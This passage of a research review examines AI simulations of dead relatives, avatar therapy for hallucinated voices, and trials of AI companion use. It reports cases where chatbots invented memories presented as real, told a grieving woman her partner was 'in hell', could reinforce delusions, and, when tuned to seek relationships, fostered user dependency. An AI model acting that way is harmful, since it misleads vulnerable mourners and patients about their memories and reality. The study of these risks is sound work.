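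One researcher stayed on camera throughout. Another, whom participants had met at the start, went off camera, passed each message to GPT-4, checked the reply, usually edited it lightly, and pasted it into the chat. Each reply took 60 to 90 seconds, so a chat can't have contained more than about 20. The researchers gave the model what participants had told them, but none of the dead person's own messages.

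Most people preferred the first-person version. One man said it felt as if he was actually talking to his grandfather, and a woman said it gave her "the closure I needed so bad". But a woman who had lost her mother found it "almost too real" and preferred the third-person version. Another participant reacted emotionally only to the third-person chat, and a third participant thought that chat was more like her grandmother, who used to talk at people rather than with them. CU Boulder slightly overstates the result when it reports that people preferred the first-person version "across the board".

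Participants cared more about tone than about facts. One man said the AI got his stepfather's background right but called him "champ", which his stepfather would never have done, and after that he couldn't get back into the conversation. A woman recognised her grandmother in "mija", a Spanish endearment, but not in the other Spanish phrases. Others found the replies too long, more like emails than texts. Designers can learn from this, but a system that uses the right endearments may also seem authentic whatever it claims.

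The third-person version didn't keep people at the distance its designers intended. Some called it "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it introduced itself as speaking about that person. Nobody switched the other way, from addressing the person to talking about them. Drama therapists also use third person to give a player more distance, but they have the player change "I" to "she". Here only the AI's wording changed, so the mourners could still say "you".

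Many participants thought regular use could become a problem. One woman worried she would come to rely on the voice. She worried more about her brother. Months after a death, he was still asking how the person could have done this to him, and she thought he might get addicted to looking for an answer. According to CU Boulder, all 16 participants said they would use the technology again, and almost all feared what it might do to grieving relatives. They may have been right, since those relatives were often struggling more than the participants were, though people also tend to think others are more easily influenced than they are.

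The study can't show whether either chat helped anyone grieve, because Manning and colleagues had no comparison group, did not measure grief and did not follow people up. Nine of the 16 participants had lost the person at least five years earlier, and only two within the past year. Ten were mourning a grandparent, and none a partner or a child. Spending an hour telling two attentive researchers about a grandmother might be moving even without AI. A researcher also read every reply before the participant saw it, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when a system produces something cruel and nobody stops it.

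Jack Manning, who lost his sister when they were children, told CU Boulder that he found it frightening to imagine himself at 11, alone late at night, with ChatGPT answering as her.

### People who tried it on their own

In *The "Conversation" about Loss*, Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten mourners, nine of them men, who had already used chatbots. Five had used one to simulate the person who died. The other five talked to Replika, a companion chatbot, as a friend or romantic partner.

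One man who had never been close to his father used Project December to have the conversation they had missed. He knew it was a simulation but found it "strangely therapeutic", and was touched when the simulated father offered to pray for him, as his real father would have. A woman talked to her simulated father late at night because she didn't want to keep telling her friends the same things. She still thought talking to friends and family helped more.

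A software engineer trained a chatbot on real conversations with his father. On special days he let his daughter, who had never met her grandfather, talk to it. He was with her, and because he had known the real man, he could explain things the chatbot couldn't, as he sometimes had to. A child in her position using it alone would have no memories to compare with its answers.

These accounts are mostly favourable. Several people said the chatbot complemented their relationships with the living, though the researchers had worried it might lead them to withdraw. But Xygkou and colleagues looked for participants in online communities, including forums about particular chatbots, where people who had tried one and hated it were less likely to be. The chatbots in the study were also older systems that often produced nonsense.

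Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to a simulation of a dead person for between one month and two years. They report in *Remember You* that the simulation's mistakes could remind users that they were talking to an AI and prompt them to step back. If so, a newer model that makes fewer obvious mistakes would give users fewer of these reminders.

Seventeen of the 26 people used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot. They put a good deal of work into their simulations. One woman included her grandmother's regrets and illnesses but left out anything that might shame the family. A man excused his simulated uncle's forgetfulness because his real uncle had been old. When the simulation of her father sounded wrong, another woman told it, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way."

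With each correction, the simulation moves closer to the user's idea of the person. The woman who corrected the simulation of her father also said she would gradually forget his stern side, because she didn't want him to become like that. Some people who knew her father might not recognise him in the simulation she ends up with.

Users also described being comforted. One had felt guilty ever since thinking, while her grandmother was suffering, that her grandmother might be better off dead. She felt that the AI grandmother was forgiving her, and said this helped even though she knew it wasn't real. Grace's imagined sister forgave her for reasons that Grace already knew to be true. A chatbot can express forgiveness without such reasons, so its forgiveness is easier to get but may be harder to believe the next day. Li and Lan did not measure how long the relief lasted.

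### The scarf

One participant, aged 29, showed her AI grandmother an old photograph. It replied that the day had been very windy, and that she had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. The woman didn't remember this and couldn't tell whether she had forgotten it or the AI had invented it.

The model had almost certainly made the story up, since its only sources were the photograph and whatever she had told it. Her grandmother was dead, so she couldn't ask her. But the journalist David Kushner made an AI version of his 92-year-old mother while she was still alive. When it described how happy his mother had been listening to jazz in her black chair, he could check that with her.

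The Oxford philosopher Helena Ward calls this kind of harm **mnemonic distortion**. According to SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026), which describes her November 2026 paper, Ward compares a simulation to a biography that contains unmarked invented passages. A reader who knows the subject sees that the familiar parts are right and so believes the unfamiliar parts too. In her view, this can also happen to people who only want to feel close to the person who died. Someone who asks a simulated father about today's news comes away with a belief about what he would have thought.

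Ward accepts that memory is unreliable and that relatives' stories change it too. Daniel's sister could tell him something false about Irene, but he could ask her how she knew, and she might have been there. If he asked a model the same question, it would usually generate another plausible sentence.

Nobody knows how common this is. Ward's argument is philosophical, and one woman's doubt about a scarf falls short of a lasting false memory. The worry is plausible, though, because AI-edited images and videos gave people false memories in research cited by Li and Lan. A direct test would have willing users talk to a simulation that sometimes invents harmless events, then ask them months later which events had happened.

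Ward also thinks the risk depends on design. A system could show the message or recording behind each memory it mentions, and tell the user when there isn't one. This would interrupt the conversation, and participants in Manning and colleagues' study valued conversations that flowed. A less intrusive rule would let the system chat freely about the present but describe past events only from records.

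Research that follows users over time would help answer these questions. Laura Skov Illum's doctoral project at Aarhus University, *Conversations with the dead*, uses interviews and ethnography to study how these systems affect mourners, and includes some quantitative work on how many people use them. It has no results listed yet. Manning's laboratory has started a study with mental health professionals.

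### Is it make-believe?

The philosophers Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler argue that someone can talk to a simulation of the dead without fooling themselves. *Postmortem Avatars in Grief Therapy* (Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) explains this account through the case of Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of Replika, who made a chatbot of her friend Roman after he died in a car accident. On this account, Kuyda pretended for a while that Roman was there and talked to him in the way they used to talk, without believing she had reached him.

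Amy Kurzweil and Daniel Story compare talking with a chatbot that speaks as a dead person to theatre in which the audience takes part. The chatbot is like an improviser who has studied a character sketch, and the mourner helps make up the scene. At one performance of *Dionysus in 69* in New York, audience members rescued the character Pentheus by carrying the actor out of the building, though presumably none of them thought the actor was about to die. A volunteer had to take over the part.

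Users often say they know the AI is not the person who died. Joshua Barbeau, who used Project December to simulate his dead fiancée, said, "Intellectually, I know it's not really Jessica". The people Xygkou and colleagues interviewed repeatedly said similar things. Participants need the same awareness in the chair exercise and in any scene played at aesthetic distance.

Christi Angel's case is harder to explain as theatre. She talked to a simulation of her dead partner, Cameroun, and said that she knew it was an AI but felt she was talking to him. Then it told her he was "in hell", which badly upset Angel, a practising Christian. She could in principle have dismissed this as a bad line, but she believed that hell was real, and Cameroun had been a real man, so the line made a claim about something outside the scene. Unlike Tom, who could reject what his double said in psychodrama because he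 knew his own feelings, Angel did not know where Cameroun was.

Other cases are less clear. Rebecca Nolan made a "DadBot" of her father, who died when she was 14. While working on it, she learned that her mother was dying, and part of her thought that if the bot worked, she wouldn't have to lose her mother too. In the study by Manning and colleagues, a woman whose grandmother had promised to visit her after dying thanked the AI for keeping the promise and asked it to come again. She may have been playing along wholeheartedly or half believing it, and she might not have been able to say which.

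Hatherley and colleagues mention several philosophical ideas that might explain such states. One is **alief**, an automatic reaction that persists although the person believes otherwise, like fear on a glass floor that you know will hold. They also distinguish the claim that users treat these conversations as make-believe from the claim that users should. Angel's distress is evidence that users don't always do so, and a reason to take seriously the claim that they should. Kurzweil and Story suggest that the chatbot should sometimes break character to check on the user.

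Even a user who never forgets that the roleplay is pretend can pick up false beliefs from it. Readers of a historical novel know that the author invented the dialogue, but some still come away with a wrong idea of what Napoleon did. The woman with the photograph knew that she was talking to an AI, but she could not tell from that whether there had been a scarf.

### The proposal for supervised use

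Hatherley and colleagues, philosophers and computer scientists in Copenhagen, argue that grief therapists might one day make good use of these systems. They imagine Eric, a man in his twenties whose mother has died of cancer. They define his use of a simulation of her as therapeutic if a professional recommends or oversees it for a treatment goal. For example, Eric's therapist might ask him to talk to the simulation for a week and bring a journal of his reactions to the next session. If he made the simulation on his own, using it wouldn't count as therapy, even if it comforted him.

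The paper suggests two ways to use the simulation. In the first, it supplies the dead person's side of the chair exercise. A patient might start with a letter, go on to an empty chair and only then try the AI, so that each step feels more real than the last. The therapist could later space out the conversations until they stop, which the paper calls a "soft goodbye".

The second use is closer to art therapy, in which mourners sometimes draw the dead person or make a memory box. Eric would have to decide which of his mother's sayings to include and whether to give the AI her temper. Much of the benefit, if there is any, would come from making these choices, so he might get it before the AI wrote anything. This makes the second use the safer proposal. Current services leave little room for it because they tend to have users pick personality traits from a menu.

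The argument for the first use is that it extends something therapists already do, but, as Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge, it also changes the most important part of the exercise. In the chair exercise, patients reflect on what they know about the person, while a model's reply need not draw on that knowledge. Hatherley and colleagues also describe the AI as a kind of gradual exposure. This is doubtful because Bryant's patients faced the death itself, whereas Eric could talk for hours to a cheerful simulation of his mother without facing her death.

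A trial could settle some of this by randomly assigning patients to give the dead person's replies themselves or to hear an AI give them. Researchers would compare the two groups' grief some months later and check whether their memories had changed. Hatherley and colleagues say current systems are not ready for clinics and want trials before anyone uses the method.

### Objections and replies

Critics say that a simulation lets people avoid their grief. Hatherley and colleagues reply that the idea of "natural" grieving is unclear, and that doctors already give mourners antidepressants because they work. Their reply addresses the objection that the technology is unnatural, but not the worry about avoidance, which can prolong grief with or without an AI. The comparison with antidepressants isn't very encouraging either, since the one in Shear's trial didn't significantly help with grief.

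On deception, they argue that an imagined conversation has to feel real to do any good. That may be true, but the single-session chairwork studies suggest that stronger feeling doesn't necessarily bring more relief. They also think it condescending to assume that mourners can't tell fiction from reality. That seems fair as a general point, but part of their evidence is Xygkou and colleagues' interviews with ten volunteers, which can't show that most mourners can tell the difference.

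Addiction is another risk, and a company may have a financial reason to encourage it. Hatherley and colleagues compare these companies to drug makers, which can also profit from dependence. Governments regulate drug makers instead of banning their products. But a pharmacist hands over a fixed number of pills, whereas Eric could keep opening the app at any hour for the rest of the year, even if his therapist recommended only a week of conversations. She would know only what he chose to put in his journal.

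The dead may also have a claim not to be simulated, or at least not to be misrepresented. In reply, Hatherley and colleagues compare the simulation to an actor, who may take liberties when playing a historical figure. They would let a therapist leave out an abusive parent's hostile language to help a patient forgive. This is a reasonable answer to the concern about the dead parent's dignity, but the patient differs from a theatre audience. His own memory may be the main record of what the parent did, so the therapist would have to make very clear what she had removed. The reply also doesn't address the rest of the family, who may disagree about whether a simulation should exist at all, as Manning and colleagues note.

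Several of these replies depend on the therapist, who can turn away a patient at risk of delusion, notice when the pretence is failing and stop the conversation. They therefore don't show that products people use alone are safe. If a simulation is acceptable because of the therapist's judgement, an app that lacks this judgement is more concerning. Hatherley and colleagues treat the risks of consumer use as real. But harm among people using apps alone wouldn't prove that supervised use is harmful.

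A consumer product could still take some precautions, such as asking how recent the death was, limiting the number of conversations, agreeing with the user in advance on which will be the last, and refusing to say where the dead person is now. These precautions are guesses based on what therapists do, and they would reach only some mourners. Replika and Character.AI aren't advertised as ways to talk to the dead, and a general chatbot may have no way to detect that it is playing a dead person unless the user mentions it.

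The last objection is that therapists may not need a language model for this. In deepfake therapy, which some clinicians are exploring, software gives the therapist the dead person's face, but she decides what to say. Hatherley and colleagues answer that the patient then has no part in creating the simulation, and that no therapist could match the phrasing and detail of a model trained on the dead person's messages. But a patient could coach the therapist, as Tom coached the man who played his father. The therapist would get some details wrong, but she would know which answers she had invented and could see the patient's face while she spoke.

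## Talking back to a hallucinated voice: avatar therapy

In avatar therapy, much as in deepfake therapy, software supplies a character's face and voice and a therapist chooses the words. The character represents a voice that the patient hallucinates. Many people with schizophrenia and related conditions hear voices that insult or threaten them. Craig, Rus-Calafell and colleagues write in *AVATAR therapy for auditory verbal hallucinations in people with psychosis* (2018) that such voices persist despite treatment in a quarter of people with psychotic conditions.

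Julian Leff of University College London invented avatar therapy in 2008. It has been tested more thoroughly than any other kind of dialogue with a digital character, and its patients are people many would want to keep away from frightening characters.

### A course of avatar therapy

In the first session, the patient spends about 20 minutes building the avatar on a computer. Software alters the therapist's voice, and the patient moves sliders for qualities such as pitch and roughness until it sounds like the voice they hear. They also choose and adjust a face, which can be a devil, a witch or a robot. Garety, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Digital AVATAR therapy for distressing voices in psychosis*, treat a match of about 70% as good enough, so that patients don't feel pressured to make it perfect.

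In each later session, the therapist and patient first discuss what to tackle, and sometimes rehearse. The therapist then goes to another room and watches the patient by webcam. For about ten minutes, she speaks as the avatar through the software and coaches the patient in her own voice, combining psychodrama's roles of helper and director. Afterwards they discuss the dialogue, and the patient gets a recording to play at home.

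In *AVATAR Therapy for Distressing Voices* (Ward, Rus-Calafell and colleagues, 2020), the avatar begins with the insults the patient hears, word for word, but the therapist leaves out commands to harm oneself or someone else. The therapist ends each dialogue on a "win", such as the patient saying something good about themselves. As the patient's answers get firmer, the avatar starts to concede, with lines like "You are stronger than I thought".

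The therapist has to time this carefully. One patient in the first full trial left because the avatar became nice and apologised, which their own voices would never have done. Patients might leave for the same reason if an AI character were as mild as the ones that participants in Zheng and colleagues' study complained about.

Later sessions may draw on the patient's life. Ward and colleagues reviewed 53 people who finished the therapy and found that 19 had clearly worked on trauma and six on grief. A man they call Sid heard the voice of his dead father, who had made him feel "weak and small". Over the dialogues, the avatar became a father who had not known how to express love. Sid visited the grave for the first time in years to say goodbye, and by the last session he no longer heard the voice. As with a griefbot, nobody could check whether his father had felt this way, but the therapist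 knew she had invented the avatar's account of his feelings.

### Did it help?

Craig and colleagues found that the voices people heard were much less severe at 12 weeks with avatar therapy than with supportive counselling, with an effect size of 0.8. Most of the therapists in that trial belonged to a small, experienced team. Garety and colleagues then ran AVATAR2, a randomised trial with 345 people and 19 therapists at four sites in England and Scotland. The participants had been in contact with mental health services for 13 years on average, and 94% had prescriptions for antipsychotic drugs.

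One group had six sessions of a brief form of the therapy, and another had 12 sessions of an extended form that added the work on life history. Both groups also continued their usual care, which was all the third group had. Assessors interviewed everyone without knowing who was in which group. The table gives each form's advantage over usual care as Cohen's d, with statistically significant results in bold.

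| Outcome | Form | 16 weeks | 28 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress from voices | Brief | **0.38** | 0.22 |
| Distress from voices | Extended | **0.58** | 0.38 |
| Frequency of voices | Brief | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Frequency of voices | Extended | **0.30** | **0.43** |

People started at nearly 16 on a distress scale that runs from 0 to 20, and at 16 weeks the extended form had lowered their scores by 1.6 points more than usual care. Some of that advantage may have lasted to 28 weeks, when the estimate was 0.38, as large as the brief form's significant effect at 16 weeks. But the confidence interval runs from −0.21 to 0.98, so it's uncertain whether any benefit remained. The trial also can't separate the effect of the avatar from that of many extra hours with a therapist.

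Edwards, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of AVATAR Therapy on Voice Hearing in Everyday Life*, looked for changes outside the clinic. Before treatment and at both follow-ups, 200 of the AVATAR2 participants carried a phone that prompted them ten times a day for six days. They answered about 40% of the prompts. After the extended form of the therapy, people were less upset by their voice when it was present, at both 16 and 28 weeks. The brief form made no significant difference to how upset they were.

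Neither form changed how often people reported hearing the voice when prompted by phone, although interviews had shown a drop in frequency after the extended form. People also did not report standing up to their voice any more than before, even though they had spent weeks practising it. Edwards and colleagues suggest that answering back all day could keep a person's attention on the voice. If so, the dialogues may work by making the voice less frightening rather than by training people to argue with it. The evidence is thin because only about 100 people supplied data at each follow-up, and a single untested question measured whether they stood up to the voice.

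*Immersive virtual reality-assisted therapy targeting persistent auditory verbal hallucinations* (Smith, Vernal and colleagues, 2025) reports the Danish Challenge trial, which used a stronger comparison. Patients met their avatar through a virtual reality headset in seven sessions and two later boosters. The control group had usual care with added support, meant to match the therapy in frequency and length. Among the 270 people analysed, voices were less severe at 12 weeks in the avatar group (d = 0.27).

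*The Challenge of VR for voices in psychosis*, a Mental Elf critique by a researcher who works on a different talking treatment for voices, notes that this drop was 2.26 points, while the trial team had suggested that 3 to 5 points would matter clinically. By 24 weeks the difference in severity was no longer significant, though voices still came less often. The control sessions followed no manual and varied from person to person, so they were only a loose match for the therapy.

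The Danish trial and AVATAR2 both found an average benefit of roughly two points on the same 44-point severity scale. The Danish result looks much weaker than the British ones mostly because its effect size reflects a larger standard deviation. In AVATAR2, the brief and extended forms beat usual care by 2.0 and 2.3 points at 16 weeks. Garety and colleagues divided these differences by the standard deviation at the start of the trial, 4.5 points, and got effect sizes of 0.45 and 0.52. The Danish figures imply a standard deviation of about 8.4 points. Some people gained far more than the average, including 11 Danish patients who had stopped hearing voices by 24 weeks.

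### What the sessions felt like

Christensen (2025) reports interviews with ten patients from the Challenge trial and eight therapists in *Immersive Virtual Reality–Assisted Therapy for Distressing Voices in Psychosis*. The first meeting with the avatar frightened most of the patients. One shook, panicked and collapsed in the chair. Therapists slowed or shortened the exposure for 29% of people in the trial because of anxiety. Patients also had a panic button that removed the avatar, and one said that knowing about it made them feel safe.

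Several patients described something close to aesthetic distance. One said you had to accept that "this is something we're playing". Another was glad that the avatar didn't sound exactly like the voice, because a perfect match would have made it hard to know who was speaking. In a smaller study, *Patient perspectives on modified virtual reality-assisted therapy for persistent auditory verbal hallucinations* (Rasmussen, Vernal and colleagues, 2026), 15 patients tried changes such as familiar settings and avatars that showed emotion. Most thought the changes helped, but opinions varied.

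People could also feel too detached from the avatar or too affected by it. Rutter-Eley, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *It Felt Good to Be Able to Say That Out Loud*, interviewed 19 people from AVATAR2, including three who had dropped out. One man left while he was still building his avatar because he felt he was "talking to a stranger". A woman found hers realistic and completed five dialogues, but she was going home and crying at night and stopped the therapy.

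The therapist's double role could be uncomfortable. A Danish patient said the therapist had to be "both hero and villain". A British patient who liked her therapist said it sometimes hurt to know that the therapist was speaking the insults. Therapists disliked saying them too, but one argued that a milder version would not expose the patient to the voice at all. Trust seems to have made this bearable. All 19 people in the British interviews said they felt safe and supported, including the three who left the therapy.

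Patients could not always use what they had learned once they were at home. One woman could stand up to her avatar, but when the real voice got loud she forgot the sessions and screamed back at it. For another patient, the avatar's face and voice merged for a time with other things he was seeing and hearing. He had feared this, but came to think it had helped him connect the exercise to his voices.

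### Serious adverse events

The voices sometimes opposed the therapy. One Danish patient's voice ordered them to stop attending and became so threatening that the patient went into hospital. The patient later returned and finished the course.

Smith and colleagues recorded six serious adverse events that the therapy might have caused. Five were hospital admissions for worsening voices and one was an episode of self-harm. That is about one event for every 23 of the 140 people assigned to the therapy. The Mental Elf adds that 37% of patients got worse temporarily, and that 30% of the avatar group went into hospital during the 12 weeks, compared with 22% of the control group. With groups of this size, the true admission rate in the avatar group could be anywhere from about 2 percentage points lower than in the control group to 18 points higher. The Mental Elf also questions how thoroughly the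 team monitored harm.

In AVATAR2, the independent safety committee attributed no serious event to the therapy. It rated six events as possibly related because they happened close in time to the treatment and it couldn't rule out a connection. They involved five people, about 2% of the 230 assigned to avatar therapy. In each case the clinical team also identified other likely causes, such as drug use or stress.

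Serious events were more common in the extended group, where 28 of 114 people had at least one, compared with 14 of 115 in usual care and 14 of 116 in the brief group. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that wide. Garety and colleagues think part of the gap arose because therapists saw these patients for longer and so heard about more events, and some of the events were physical illnesses. Eight people in each group had a psychiatric admission, which supports this explanation. But six people in the extended group needed a crisis team, compared with two in usual care, and three harmed themselves, compared with none. Two people in the extended group died, one of them by suicide, and the committee judged both deaths unrelated to the therapy.

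Avatar therapy, like drama therapy, has no tested list of people who should avoid it. The AVATAR2 trial excluded anyone in an acute mental health crisis. Ward and colleagues found no absolute reason to turn someone away, but they think the therapy suits people less well if the voices they hear have no clear character.

### A hostile character with and without a therapist

These trials are good evidence that a frightening character is not always harmful, even for people with psychosis. This may be partly because the patient has already heard the avatar's insults. A man who hears "you are worthless" forty times a day is harmed little by hearing it once more, and this time he has help answering it. Leah's AI bully, by contrast, left her with the memory of a cruel remark she had not heard before.

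The avatar's hostility also follows a plan. The therapist knows roughly when it will ease and what the patient should be able to say by then. If she sees the patient freeze, she can stop playing the avatar mid-sentence and spend the rest of the session on what happened. The trials tested these elements together. Nobody has compared an avatar that becomes less hostile with one that stays hostile, and such a trial would be hard to justify. It is reasonable to infer that the plan matters, but its effect has not been measured separately.

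None of the trials tested a character without a clinician controlling it. If a patient typed the voice's insults into a character app and asked the AI to repeat them, it might refuse, or apologise within a few messages. It might also continue the abuse for as long as he kept replying, or repeat a command to hurt himself that a therapist would have left out. Chatbots sometimes reinforce delusions, so it could also agree that the voice belongs to a real demon. In AVATAR2, distressing persecutory beliefs fell after the extended form of the therapy and were still lower at 28 weeks (d = 0.68), but a trained therapist chose the avatar's lines.

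All the participants were also under the care of a specialist mental health team, which could step in between sessions. Someone using an app may have no such team, or one that knows nothing about the app.

### Avatars voiced by an AI

The British team is developing a version in which an AI supplies the avatar's side of the dialogue. NIHR Maudsley BRC's *AVATAR*, from a London research centre that supports the project, calls it AVATAR-AI and describes training a widely available workforce to support it. Wellcome's *AVATAR*, from the charity that funds the work, says the aim is to offer the therapy more widely, since staff would need less training to deliver it. Garety and colleagues also hope patients could practise on their phones between sessions. Neither organisation reports results yet.

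These two uses are different. If an AI voices the avatar while a trained person watches, that person can still stop the scene and talk to the patient afterwards, and would no longer have to insult someone they are trying to help. But the AI would have to judge when the avatar should yield to the patient, or take instructions from the person watching.

Practice at home might have helped the woman who forgot her sessions when the voice she heard got loud, but no therapist would have been watching. In one Danish session, a fault in the headset played a patient's own words back to her in a loop. Her therapist took 10 to 15 seconds to notice, and the patient's voices were worse for a short time afterwards. If she had been using a phone at home, she would have had to recognise the fault herself while hearing both the loop and her voices.

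Before anyone tests unsupervised practice, a trial could randomly assign patients to an avatar voiced by a therapist or by an AI, with a clinician present in both groups. To compare safety, the trial would need about 550 people in each group, nearly twice as many in total as AVATAR2 and Challenge combined. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious events from 4% of patients to 8%.

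## What studies of AI character users have found

Avatar therapy trials treat a few hundred patients at a time, and a clinician chooses everything the avatar says. Far more people talk to AI for company on their own. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Far more used general assistants such as ChatGPT (68%) than products built for companionship (5%).

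Kieserman and colleagues cite an estimate that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion by spring 2025. But in a survey of 1,060 teenagers cited in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), only 12% used one for emotional or mental health support. Most of the teenagers who had used a companion probably did so for other reasons.

### What people play

On Character.AI, much of the play is romance or adventure. Kieserman and colleagues analysed descriptions of 1,468 of the most popular characters and 1,000 chosen at random, along with 2,078 Reddit posts. A typical popular character had exchanged about 29 million messages with users, compared with about 800 for a typical random one. The popular group is therefore a better guide to what people play.

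In the romances, users usually play opposite a young man who has some power over them, such as a boss whose assistant they play. A substantial number of these set-ups involve violence or unequal power. Other users build a story in a fantasy world with the AI. Some users complained that characters pushed scenes further into sex or violence than they wanted, while many complained of too little of either. The researchers read what creators wrote about their characters but not the chats, so they can't tell how the scenes went.

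In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom shared chat transcripts. Only 12% of users chose companionship as their main reason for using the service, but 51% used words like "friend" or "partner" to describe their chatbot. Emotional or social support came up in 80% of the chat sessions, romantic roleplay in 68%, and dark or illicit scenarios in 31%.

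The researchers' 80% figure includes any session in which language models found the theme of emotional support, so a scene in which a healer comforts a wounded soldier could count. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that these sessions "revolved around" seeking support, but the theme only had to appear in them. Similarly, many people who play love scenes apparently don't think of the chatbot as a partner, since only 12% of users described the relationship itself as romantic.

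### Relief after a chat

Talking to a friendly AI character makes people feel a little less lonely right afterwards. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) describes one experiment in which people spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI called Jessie, chatting with a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about the same amount after chatting with Jessie (d = 0.25) as after chatting with the stranger (d = 0.24). It did not change significantly after YouTube, and it rose slightly among people who did nothing. The researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits for failing a check on the questions, but the results held when they included those people.

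A later experiment with 1,381 people comes closest to testing the effect of the character itself. Everyone talked to the same model, GPT-4, under different instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points on a 100-point scale when the model played a character named Jessie, and by 2.1 points when it acted as a formal assistant that avoided emotional responses. A version that would only help with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar made no significant difference. Jessie's advantage came largely from making people feel heard. But Jessie had both a personality and a warmer manner, so a warm assistant without a character might have done just as well.

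De Freitas and colleagues also had people talk to Jessie every day for a week, while a control group only rated how lonely they felt. The chats lowered loneliness by 5.9 points on average, and on most days people who had just finished chatting were less lonely than the control group.

But the relief doesn't seem to have lasted until the next day. Over the week, Jessie's users had an average loneliness score of 36.6 just before their chats. The control group's averages on three of those days were 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1, so people returning to Jessie were about as lonely as people who had never used it.

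### Trials lasting weeks

Brief relief could still add up over a month, or the chats could replace time with friends. Several teams have run longer trials. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared the companion app Replika with word games. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which new students texted a chatbot or one another. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial by OpenAI and MIT, gave everyone ChatGPT and varied how they used it. Kirk and colleagues varied how hard an AI tried to form a relationship with its user.

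| Trial | People | Length | What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults | 3 weeks | Replika or word games, at least 10 minutes a day | No significant difference in loneliness or social health |
| UBC | 296 first-term students | 2 weeks | A supportive chatbot, a fellow student, or a one-sentence daily journal | Only students who texted each other became less lonely |
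| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | 4 weeks | ChatGPT by text or in one of two voices, on free, personal or impersonal topics | Very small differences, and no group without a chatbot |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 adults | 4 weeks | AI that sought a relationship or avoided one, on emotional or political topics | Seeking a relationship made no difference to emotional or social health |

The Replika trial is the most direct test of a commercial companion against an activity without AI. Only 78 people in the Replika group and 77 in the other group finished, so the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.45 and could easily have missed a smaller one. People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had improved their relationships with family and friends, but they did no better on a separate questionnaire about their social health.

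In the student trial, loneliness fell by about nine percent among those who texted each other, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that these students had briefly met in person beforehand and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier chats. Either could have favoured the human partner. But the meeting can't explain why the chatbot did no better than writing one sentence a day.

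The same review cites a more favourable six-week study, in which college students who used a companion designed for wellness had better well-being at the end than students who didn't get the app. But the students without the app were given no other activity in its place.

Kirk and colleagues used a more precise method than the other teams. They found a pattern in a model's internal activity associated with relationship-seeking behaviour, then added or subtracted it to make five versions of the model. The warmest version joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences and confided in users. This is close to playing a character, although nobody had assigned the model one.

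After a month, people who had talked to the warmer versions were no better or worse off emotionally than those who had talked to the colder ones. The confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out even a small difference. This comparison doesn't show how either group would have done without AI. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with people who had used the AI only once, but they did not assign people to that group at random.

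The warmer versions made people more attached. Their users were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and more eager to seek AI companionship in the future. People also found the warmer versions more engaging, but this lead shrank from 11 points to 4 as the novelty wore off.

Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they increasingly missed the AI while liking it less. This figure isn't alarming on its own, because the researchers sorted people into four types by whether they came to like and miss the AI more or less, and random changes would have put about a quarter in each. The difference between the randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one extra person showed these signs. When the relationship-seeking AI also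 discussed emotional topics, there was about one extra person for every 11.

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, where ChatGPT wasn't playing a character, people who used it longer each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. The trial didn't prove that longer use caused these outcomes. Participants were randomly assigned to text or voice and to conversation topics, but they chose how long to continue after the required five minutes, and people who were already feeling lonely might well have talked for longer.

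### Two weeks without AI

Taking AI away is another way to test whether it crowds out other people. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and others for a single day. The two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the break ended.

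Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, so it would be misleading to report this as a finding about AI friends. Relationships and personal reflection made up about 3% of the collected conversations. Some participants said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or talked ideas through with colleagues. An AI can evidently replace some contact with people without acting as a friend. If Tom would otherwise have asked his sister to play their father, rehearsing with an AI could replace that evening with her.

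The result isn't certain because the effect is small and 26% of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group.

### A structured session after a breakup

Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, tested their chatbot app, overit, which is built more like a therapy session. It talks with someone about a breakup for about 20 minutes and then ends the conversation. The app has the former partner's first name, but the researchers don't describe a character for it to play.

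The app first prompts the user to tell the story and checks it for a harsh conclusion, such as "I'm not good enough". It then prompts the user for evidence for and against that conclusion, suggests other explanations for what happened, and ends with a question about what has changed. One model call generates the reply while another checks whether the user has made progress.

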